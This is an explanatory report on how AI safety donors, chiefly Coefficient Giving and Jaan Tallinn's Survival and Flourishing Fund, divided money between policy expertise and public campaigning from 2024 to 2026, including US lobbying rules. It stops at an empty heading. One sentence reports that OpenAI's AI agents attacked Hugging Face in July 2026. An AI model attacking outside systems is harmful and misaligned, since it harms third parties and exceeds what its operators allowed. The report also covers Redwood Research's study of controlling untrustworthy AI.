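# How philanthropists divided AI safety money between inside-track policy work and public campaigning, 2024 to 2026

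## Inside-track work, public campaigning, and the rules on paying for them

AI safety philanthropy funds work to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes mass deaths, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm. Some of the money pays for technical research, and some pays people to change what governments do about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, a small number of donors decided where most of the policy money went. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns under its own name. In 2026, people who had become rich through AI companies joined them. Many of these donors, and many of the people they fund,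 come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

A donor who wants better AI policy can fund inside-track policy work, which uses research, expert advice, staff placement and private briefings to try to influence officials through access and trust. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit with Open Philanthropy among its main funders, recruits people with technical knowledge and places them as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow in a senator's office can explain an AI bill when the office needs help with it.

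The donor can instead pay for public campaigning, which aims to change policy through public pressure, using advertising, mass contact with legislators, local groups and protest. PauseAI US wants a global treaty against building AI that matches or exceeds humans until people know how to keep it under control. By 2025 the organization had more than 15 local groups, which hold information evenings and workshops where members contact their elected representatives.

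Advocacy is any effort to persuade decision-makers to adopt a policy, which includes lobbying and public campaigning but not research alone. A think tank is doing research when it compares licensing schemes for AI developers, and advocacy when its director takes the comparison to a senator and asks for a licensing bill. Donors have paid for far more research than advocacy, and one rough estimate from 2025 puts direct advocacy at under 3% of AI safety money.

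Most recipients fit on a scale from quiet to loud methods. At the quiet end are university centres such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which publishes analysis and lends its experts to officials. Next come think tanks such as RAND, a research institute with long ties to the Defense Department. Then come lobbying groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose staff ask Congress for particular measures, and the Secure AI Project, which works on bills in state legislatures. Beyond them are grassroots campaigns like PauseAI US and, at the loud end, protest groups like Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. A group's place on this scale is only loosely related to how much it asks for. The Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, asked for a federal licensing regime, a far stronger demand than most advertising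 campaigns make, mostly in private meetings with congressional staff.

Several groups use more than one approach. The Future of Life Institute funds academics, employs lobbyists and buys advertising. ControlAI, which began in Britain, briefs members of parliament in private and helps the public write to them. Encode, which grew out of a student movement, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and works on federal legislation. Even PauseAI US reports more than 100 meetings with policymakers. A grant to any of these groups pays for a mixture of work, so the totals for each approach are less precise than they look.

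### The policy turn of 2025

For about two years, inside-track work had produced results. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety the following month, and both countries set up AI safety institutes, which needed the kind of experts philanthropists had been paying to train. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. That month Britain also renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability. In June the US Commerce Department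 renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Access to officials became less useful after that, at least in Washington. Briefings work best on officials who already want to act on the problem, and many of those officials had left or had new instructions. Congress was now debating whether to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The vote is mixed evidence that broad opposition succeeds where polite advice fails, though campaigners could read it as proof. Governors, state attorneys general and a few Republican senators did much to defeat the ban, and inside-track groups could reach several of them. State governments also stayed open to experts, and California enacted a transparency law for frontier AI developers that September.

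Opposing the industry and the administration meanwhile became riskier. In August 2025, technology investors and executives announced a political operation with more than $100 million to fight strict AI rules. In October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Funders with grantees inside federal agencies now had to consider whether paying for loud criticism of the administration would make those grantees lose their access. This risk mattered much less to funders who thought the access was already worth little.

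### What each kind of organisation may do

US tax and election law also constrains the choice, much more for some donors than for others. Restrictions on lobbying and campaigning generally tighten as the tax benefits to the organisation and its donors grow, according to *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

A 501(c)(3) charity gets the most generous tax treatment, since it pays no income tax on its charitable work and donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what it does. Direct lobbying means communicating with legislators or their staff to support or oppose specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to contact legislators about that legislation.

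Much policy work does not count as lobbying. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, a charity may publish nonpartisan analysis of a bill without lobbying, provided that it does not urge legislators to act. Its staff may also press a regulator for a particular decision, since contact with the executive branch generally counts only when the charity asks an official to support or oppose legislation. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a legal report for Congress, also lists as exceptions testimony that a legislature officially requests and discussion of broad social issues that does not address specific legislation. An AI policy institute can therefore advise the Commerce Department on chip export rules every week without using any of its lobbying allowance, while every dollar a charity spends telling supporters to call their senators about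 a bill counts against its allowance.

The lobbying limit doesn't cover some public campaigning either. An advertisement about the dangers of advanced AI that mentions no legislation is probably education, and a demonstration that asks a company to stop building something is not addressed to a legislature. But the boundary is uncertain. Chung cites a 1972 appeals court case in which the judges ruled that articles urging readers to react to general policy positions were lobbying, even though they named no bill. The tax rules therefore explain part of charitable funders' preference for quiet work, but not why a funder would refuse to pay for public education about AI risk.

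By default, whether a charity's lobbying is "substantial" depends on all the facts. Courts have found less than 5% of an organisation's activity insubstantial, and in one case 16 to 20% of spending too much, but the Joint Committee on Taxation stresses that no percentage settles the matter and that volunteers' time counts as well as money. A grassroots charity with a small budget and hundreds of volunteers could therefore fail this test without spending much. It can avoid the uncertainty by filing a form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), known as the 501(h) election, to have its lobbying measured by expenditure alone. Chung cites a 2012 law review article that puts the share of eligible charities making the election at under 2%.

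A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation may lobby without limit, and may do nothing else, as long as the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. It may also campaign for candidates if that is not its primary activity, but "primary" has no fixed definition. The Joint Committee on Taxation gives the example of a group that puts up to half its spending into elections and claims to comply. Gifts to these organisations are not tax-deductible but are exempt from gift tax. The organisation reports the size of large gifts to the IRS without the donors' names. It must keep the names on file in case the IRS asks for them, but generally need not publish them.

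Many organisations want both deductible gifts and the freedom to lobby, so they set up a charity and a separate lobbying organisation. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as its lobbying counterpart. The Supreme Court pointed to this arrangement in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*, when it upheld the limits on charities. The justices reasoned that Congress had not silenced anyone, but had only declined to subsidise lobbying. The two bodies must be separately incorporated and keep separate accounts. The charity also cannot simply transfer its money to the lobbying organisation because, as Chung notes, the IRS may treat such a contribution as lobbying by the giver.

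**Private foundations** are also 501(c)(3) bodies, but their money comes from one or a few sources, typically a family, and they face stricter rules. A foundation cannot make the 501(h) election. It owes a 20% tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the expenditure in time. A manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can also owe tax personally. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* also lists spending to sway a specific election as a taxable expenditure.

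A foundation can still support charities that lobby. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, it owes no tax on a general grant that it does not earmark for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, it can also fund a project that includes lobbying, up to the project's non-lobbying budget for the year. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on reporting AI accidents, including $100,000 for lobbying on a bill, a foundation may give up to $400,000. A charity can rely on one rich foundation only to a point, because it generally has to show public support to avoid becoming a private foundation itself.

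A private foundation can make a grant to a 501(c)(4), but according to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024), the grant may pay only for charitable work, not lobbying or voter registration. The foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means checking the group's record beforehand, signing an agreement that forbids lobbying with the grant, and collecting reports on how the group spent the money. A foundation that takes these steps owes no tax even if the group then misuses the grant.

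**Donor-advised funds.** A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor advises on grants, but the sponsor owns the money. The sponsor may not pay individuals from the account or fund anything without a charitable purpose. Before paying a 501(c)(4), it must exercise expenditure responsibility. The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* lists a written ban on lobbying with the grant among the usual steps. A sponsor that breaks these rules owes a 20% tax on the payment. A manager who knowingly approved the payment owes 5%, which the U.S. Code (2023) caps at $10,000 per payment.

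The rules on lobbying are less settled for donor-advised funds than for foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Proposed IRS Regulations of Donor-Advised Funds Fall Short, Critics Say* reports that rules proposed by the Treasury and the IRS in November 2023 would prohibit the use of donor-advised fund grants to support lobbying or campaign activity, but do not indicate how a sponsor should check. The rules were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*.

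**Super PACs.** A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions to spend on messages for or against candidates, independently of the candidates' own campaigns. In exchange, it gives up the right to contribute to candidates, according to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC's) *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026). It must register once it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year on federal elections.

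A super PAC also has to report its donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public sees the group's name but not necessarily its donors' names. Groups on every side of politics combine a 501(c)(4) with a super PAC, as Public First Action does in AI safety.

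### The limit for a charity that spends $2 million

For a charity that makes the 501(h) election, the ceiling on all lobbying is 20% of its first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything beyond, up to $1 million a year. Grassroots lobbying may take at most a quarter of that ceiling. The spending in question includes salaries, overheads and the lobbying itself, but leaves out fundraising costs and some capital items. A charity that spends $2 million fills four slices of $500,000:

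| Slice of spending | Rate, all lobbying | Allowance | Rate, grassroots | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | 3.75% | $18,750 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | 1.25% | $6,250 |
| Total | | $250,000 | | $62,500 |

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a shorter formula for charities of this size, $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million, which also comes to $250,000. Political Law Briefing (2026), a law-firm publication, gave the same scale and $1 million cap in June.

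A charity may spend the whole $250,000 on direct lobbying, but no more than $62,500 of it on grassroots lobbying. Suppose it spends $200,000 on lobbying, including $150,000 on asking the public to write to Congress. It is under the overall ceiling but $87,500 over the grassroots one, so it owes a 25% tax on the excess, or $21,875. If it had spent the same $200,000 on meetings with legislators, it would have owed nothing. A charity loses its tax exemption if its overall or grassroots lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of the corresponding ceiling. On a steady $2 million budget, that means an average of more than $375,000 a year on all lobbying, or more than $93,750 on grassroots lobbying.

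The scale lets small organisations spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. A charity with a $500,000 budget may spend a fifth of it on lobbying, and the $2 million charity may spend an eighth. The $1 million cap takes effect at $17 million of spending, so a charity with a $50 million budget may use only 2%. Congress set these amounts in law in 1976 with no adjustment for inflation.

### Why an individual can fund what a foundation cannot

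Donors have generally already taken a tax deduction for the money in a foundation, and the restrictions apply to how the foundation spends it. An individual who gives from after-tax income has received no tax subsidy and faces almost none of these restrictions.

| Purpose of the gift | Individual | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at a charity | Yes, deductible | Yes | Yes |
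| General support for a charity that lobbies within its limits | Yes, deductible | Yes, with no earmark for lobbying | Yes |
| Research at a 501(c)(4) | Yes, not deductible | Yes, with expenditure responsibility | Yes, with expenditure responsibility |
| Lobbying by a 501(c)(4) | Yes, not deductible | No | Doubtful; the proposed rules would forbid it |
| A super PAC | Yes, with the donor's name on record | No | No |

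Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4). For a donor whose deduction saves 35 cents of tax on each dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs $650,000 after tax, while $650,000 given to a 501(c)(4) pays for only $650,000 of work. The charity is therefore the better choice for funding research, but the 501(c)(4) is better for grassroots lobbying. If the charity has a $2 million budget and uses its whole grassroots lobbying allowance, a proportional share of the $1 million gift pays for $31,250 of that lobbying, while the 501(c)(4) could spend all $650,000 on it. The donor cannot avoid this limit by earmarking the charitable gift for lobbying, because an earmarked gift loses its deduction.

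## Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy: the largest funder

After Facebook, Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Asana, which sells project management software. Cari Tuna left her job as a reporter at The Wall Street Journal in 2011 to work full-time on giving the couple's money away. Most of their giving goes through a private foundation, Good Ventures, and donor-advised funds, so it is subject to the limits on lobbying described above. A Forbes India profile put Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion in late 2025 and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion, which he could legally spend on lobbying or elections.

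Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a team that would research causes and advise them, and any other donor with similar principles, on grants. The team became a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, in 2017. Tuna chairs it and Alexander Berger is its chief executive.

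Open Philanthropy changed its name in 2025 to attract other donors. Those donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed that year, more than double what they gave in 2024, Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But the best-known of them, such as the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, helped start funds for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth. More than 20 other philanthropists have asked to hear about AI grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which doesn't give the amounts they contributed. As far as the public record shows, the AI programme still depends mainly on one couple.

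### The size of the AI programme

Coefficient expects its AI commitments to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) forecast more than $1 billion for the year, with $352 million committed in August alone. In March, Berger had written that he hoped AI giving would rise dramatically in 2026, but that it might not because staff might spend their time helping to found new organisations.

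Coefficient gave two reasons for the increase. Its leaders now think that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors, so they want organisations to grow early enough to use that money well.

These sums are commitments, and some cover several years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put Coefficient's expected giving for all causes in 2026 at $2 billion. About half of that is a single allocation to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else, which is hard to reconcile with an AI total above $1 billion unless the two figures count multi-year grants differently.

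None of the annual figures lists policy spending separately. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an outside digest of funders, counted about $400 million in 226 published AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025, more than ten times its figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The $49 million difference between that total and Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is not a reliable measure of policy spending, because the bulletin's figure is an estimate and the two totals come from lists with different boundaries.

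### How Coefficient chooses AI grants

In global health, Coefficient requires each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. It has no comparable formula for AI, where nobody can count the catastrophes a grant has prevented, so grantmakers use their own judgement. Tuna says she has learned to trust the people closest to the work, even when they fund things that feel less intuitive to her.

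Staff find most AI grants through their own research and contacts. The call for proposals on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, is the most detailed public account of what they look for. Applicants first wrote a short expression of interest, which took up to an hour. If staff liked it, the applicant wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours. A grantmaker then investigated the project and agreed on a budget with the applicant. Staff judged whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, whether the applicant had a good record and sound strategic judgement, what could go wrong, and whether the cost was reasonable. A first grant was typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years.

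The call listed six subjects: technical tools for governance, policy development, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Lobbying and public campaigning were not among them. Policy development meant working out a proposal in enough detail for policymakers to debate and implement it. Coefficient preferred research projects at established institutions such as think tanks and university labs, set a higher standard for unrestricted grants, and discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. Exceptional projects outside the list could still apply, but a protest group with a small budget and a short record that wanted unrestricted money would have struggled to qualify, regardless of the grantmakers' views on protest.

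Since then Coefficient has shifted staff time from open calls to finding gaps and creating organisations to fill them. It has also removed steps from its grantmaking, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

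Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will use it to look for more rigorous ways of making AI systems behave as intended. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation. The grant is $108 million up front and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now.

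Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy, received $36.6 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist to help investigate its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A few people can assess grants like these in a few weeks, and each can be worth tens of millions of dollars. Few policy groups can spend that much, which gives a funder short of staff another reason to favour technical research.

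### What the published policy grants pay for

In a sample of 25 consecutive AI entries from Open Philanthropy's grants database, including some from February 2025, ten grants totaling $21.8 million fund work on AI governance. These figures count research on AI trends as governance work because officials use it.

| Type of recipient | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $5,423,018; MIT, research on AI trends and impacts, $3,600,000 | $9,023,018 | 41% |
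| Research institutes | Epoch AI, $4,132,488; GovAI, $2,995,207; Institute for Security and Technology, $240,597 | $7,368,292 | 34% |
| Advocacy groups | Global Shield, $2,320,000; Good Ancestors Policy, $580,236 | $2,900,236 | 13% |
| Washington policy nonprofit | SeedAI, $1,610,178 | $1,610,178 | 7% |
| Training | Training for Good, $461,069; GovAI fieldbuilding, $441,613 | $902,682 | 4% |

Three-quarters of the money went to research. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage the technology, and Epoch AI collects data on how fast it is improving. The Institute for Security and Technology received its grant for work on controlling exports of AI chips. Of the two advocacy groups, Global Shield presses governments to prepare for global catastrophes in general, and Good Ancestors does similar work in Australia. The sample contains no protest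 group and no American group that campaigns mainly on AI.

The grant to Resolution is more than seven times as large as these ten grants combined. It was made in a later and much richer year, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but policy grantees have grown too. Epoch is the clearest case. In 2026 it received $68 million for three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it in the previous four years.

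The sample also leaves out grants that Coefficient does not publish, which probably matters more for policy than for research. The *AI safety funder bulletin* could not find the total of the unpublished grants. Open Philanthropy staff have said that an increasingly hostile political climate limits how open they can be without harming the groups they fund. A grant to a group that lobbies Republican senators carries much more of that risk than a grant to a university for computer science. Any total from the database is therefore a minimum, and the share going to advocacy may be too low as well, though nobody outside Coefficient can say by how much.

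### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the main lobbying group known to have received Open Philanthropy's money. It got $3 million in general support in August 2024. Its leader is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later held senior Pentagon posts. ARI's staff have asked Congress to fund the government's AI safety institute and to keep strict controls on chip exports. In 2025 they lobbied against the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. Carson has since also moved into election spending.

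ARI is a 501(c)(4), and a private foundation may not fund such a group's lobbying. Either the grant's terms barred its use for lobbying, or the money came from outside Good Ventures, for example from Moskovitz's own after-tax income. The couple are evidently willing to fund some lobbying, since Forbes India lists it, along with research and policy advocacy, among the ways they try to influence AI companies through grants.

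The grant equaled less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, and it is unclear whether the support continued. ARI was also a very conventional lobbying group. It was led by a former congressman, worked with both parties, and asked for measures that many members of Congress already supported. The grant is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy had no absolute rule against lobbying, but weak evidence that it would fund a less conventional group to do it.

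### The Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy's funding for staff placement came earlier and drew much more attention. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for technology policy fellowships in Washington, and the fellows became the first cohort of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains its fellows and pays their salaries while they work in government or at a think tank.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article connected the fellowships to the funder's links with OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards speculative future disasters. They also thought that some policies favoured in the funder's circle, such as licences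 for advanced AI, would protect the leading companies from competition. A specialist in congressional ethics objected to the arrangement, arguing that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon says it takes no positions on legislation and that fellows answer to the offices that host them. Privately paid fellows are also an old practice in Washington, where the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973.

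The reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy was directing the fellows, for which Politico had no direct evidence, but it does less to answer the concern about selection. A funder that chooses which kind of expertise to subsidise can influence what an office worries about without instructing any fellow. That is more or less the purpose of staff placement, and defenders of the programme would add that it benefits offices short of technical staff. But Politico's article did not identify a bill that a fellow had changed at the funder's wish, and the programme's influence on legislation is as hard to demonstrate as the harms its critics fear.

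The episode also showed that quiet policy work carries its own reputational risk. Advertisers and protesters state their aims openly, but journalists who discover a network of advisers with one main funder may describe it as covert influence. In 2025 the White House made a similar complaint about effective altruism as a whole.

### Why Coefficient funds so little campaigning

Coefficient has never published a full account of its policy on lobbying, campaigns and protest, and most of the explanation comes from individual staff. Trevor Levin, who joined Open Philanthropy in June 2023 and works on AI policy, gave the most detailed explanation later that year, in an online exchange with a critic who asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund the main campaigning groups. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

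Levin was open to advocacy. Open Philanthropy had already funded advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and the economist Sam Hammond, because both understood the technical problems and had a record of getting policy ideas across to the right people. Levin's main condition was that people do the kind of advocacy they are good at. He wanted former congressional staff to meet congressional staff, strong writers to build an audience, and people who had run successful animal welfare campaigns to try the same techniques on AI. He thought matching people to their skills mattered most where a clumsy attempt could put officials off the whole subject.

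His second concern was accuracy. He worried that support campaigners won with simplified or overconfident claims would not last, since members of Congress had already begun to question the rigour of AI safety research. He thought some of the most useful advocacy looks a lot like research, because it turns an argument that only specialists can follow into one that officials can examine and criticise. He also wanted the issue to stay bipartisan and advocates to avoid further alienating mainstream AI researchers and people who work on bias and fairness.

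He was undecided about protest. He approved of a demonstration at Meta where activists gave employees copies of a GovAI paper, and he thought raising public awareness of catastrophic risk was valuable. But he had doubts about campaigning for a pause in AI development. The public seemed to like the idea, but it might backfire with the experts policymakers consult. He also thought the activists sometimes overstated their claims.

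Levin developed the worry about backfire in a later note, *tlevin's shortform*. He argued that people in AI safety rely too much on the idea of the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. On that view, a radical demand helps moderates by making their proposals look reasonable. Levin thought it could instead make the radicals' allies look unreasonable too, while a small change that passes is often hard to reverse. One commenter pointed out that industry has an incentive to describe even mild regulation as extreme, so moderation may offer little protection. The commenter also argued that bold public statements had helped to widen the debate.

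Both sides can cite real cases, but neither has strong evidence about AI in particular. Levin's position follows from the kind of influence Open Philanthropy sought. A funder that has spent years placing experts and building think tanks has more to lose from a backlash than one that starts with nothing in Washington. This reasoning also makes the preference hard to change, because every new inside-track grant adds to what a campaign might damage.

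Berger's view of philanthropy also suggests a preference for inside-track work over public campaigning. He told Smith that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case that might never win a majority of voters, and that the technical experts it trains could later work for regulators. Mass campaigning, by contrast, gets its power from having many voters on its side.

The donors also limit what they will fund. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would withdraw from several causes, and Moskovitz explained in public comments that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation as well as costing money. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance team, later complained in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum of growing misconceptions about what his colleagues fund and why, and set out to correct some of them. A reader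 noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures and suspected that it would not fund right-of-centre policy groups. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that Open Philanthropy had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks.

If that is right, it hurt the inside-track approach as much as any refusal to fund protest. Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress that month, and Open Philanthropy had reportedly dropped the think tanks with the best access to them.

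### Whether the position changed in 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to run its US AI policy work and its relations with government. Muehlhauser's team kept AI governance and international policy. Watney had worked at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and at two free-market organisations, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, so his appointment may help Coefficient recover some of its access on the right. Coefficient also began hiring policy staff in Washington.

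This is a larger commitment to the same approach. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney described philanthropy's task as putting "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". The September update on scaling up does not mention lobbying, public campaigns or protest.

Coefficient now asks for some kinds of advocacy. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy development, advising and advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps Coefficient would like people to fill. Coefficient also wants projects that press for better "model specifications", the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave. Tuna counts journalism about the direction of AI among the programme's aims because it informs the public. But Coefficient has shown interest only in informing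 the public, not in organising it to put pressure on legislators.

There is no public record of a grant from Coefficient or Open Philanthropy to PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI or any other AI protest group. Some of Moskovitz's money could still reach such a group through Lightcone Commons, a new fund he was among the first to back. The fund expects to give away about $20 million in 2026 and uses the same selection procedure as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported campaigners. Lightcone Commons is due to make its first recommendations on 23 October.

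### The charge that ties to Anthropic bias its choices

The people behind Coefficient have several ties to Anthropic, whose main business would stop under a binding halt to the development of more powerful models. Critics suspect that these ties are why Coefficient avoids groups demanding a halt.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and, Tuna said, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

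Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its co-chief executive until 2023, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, while he was in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance. He had a legal duty to Anthropic when he was deciding whether to fund policy groups that might want the company regulated. This is arguably the most direct of the three conflicts, and it gets less attention than the marriage.

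Moving the stake took away the couple's prospect of personal profit, but a higher Anthropic valuation now means more money for their causes. They still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, though a weaker one than private gain.

The timing of the grants partly supports Coefficient. The funder already favoured research and expert advice before Anthropic began in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from December 2020, described a programme of research, scholarships, career advice and training for governments, with grantees including GovAI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The stake therefore cannot explain the preference, but the family tie could, because Karnofsky was already close to the Amodeis when they were at OpenAI.

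Jaan Tallinn's record is better evidence against the money explanation, because it suggests that a large stake in Anthropic doesn't prevent a donor from paying for campaigns against the company's interests. He led the same 2021 funding round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he funds, has still supported groups that want to restrict or halt AI development.

Coefficient has funded campaigning in other fields. It was the first large funder of the movement to build more housing in American cities, which depended on organisers and activists, and Berger still counts that among its greatest successes. Its farm animal programme has supported groups that use public pressure to win promises from food companies. A general dislike of campaigning therefore cannot explain its caution on AI. The explanation must be specific to AI, and possible reasons include the ties to Anthropic.

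The defence is that grantmakers sincerely think research is safer to fund. A failed research project usually wastes money and time. A failed campaign can make AI safety a partisan issue, attach it to exaggerated claims or turn officials against the experts advising them, all of which is hard to undo. Campaigns on housing and hen cages do not carry the same risk. After a clumsy housing campaign in one city, campaigners elsewhere can still try again, while American policy on advanced AI may depend on a few hundred people in Washington. Levin gave reasons of this kind in 2023, but he also praised one protest and wanted animal campaigners to try their techniques on AI, which someone protecting Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

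The sincere explanation accounts for most of the pattern, especially the heavy spending on research since before Anthropic existed, but it doesn't rule out bias in the cases that matter most to campaigners. Friendship and marriage affect whose judgement people trust, and people who know Anthropic's founders well may sincerely find it more plausible that responsible companies can build advanced AI safely than that everyone should stop. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart, because Coefficient Giving has no formula for AI grants and doesn't publish its reasons for rejections.

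The conflict may also grow. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the fortunes that AI company listings will create. Berger thinks those fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. So far the couple's Facebook money has paid for most of the grants, which supports his claim. It will be harder to defend if Anthropic's employees become major donors and the grants still include no group that wants their company to stop.

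## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: how its 2025 round divided $34 million

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was an early investor in two leading AI companies, DeepMind and Anthropic. For more than a decade he has also funded work on the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the backers of a research fund of more than $10 million, which began in late 2023.

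Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which describes itself as a website that organises donations, not as a grantmaking entity. The earliest rounds drew mostly on a donor-advised fund, but since 2021 the grant list has shown Tallinn as the source of nearly every grant. If he gives as an individual, he is not bound by the rules that stop a foundation from paying for lobbying. That would explain why lobbying groups appear regularly among his grants but rarely among Coefficient's published ones.

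The fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI that year. Coefficient relies on its own staff to choose grants, while Tallinn asks a dozen outsiders to evaluate the applications and lets each of them direct part of his money.

### How the S-Process works

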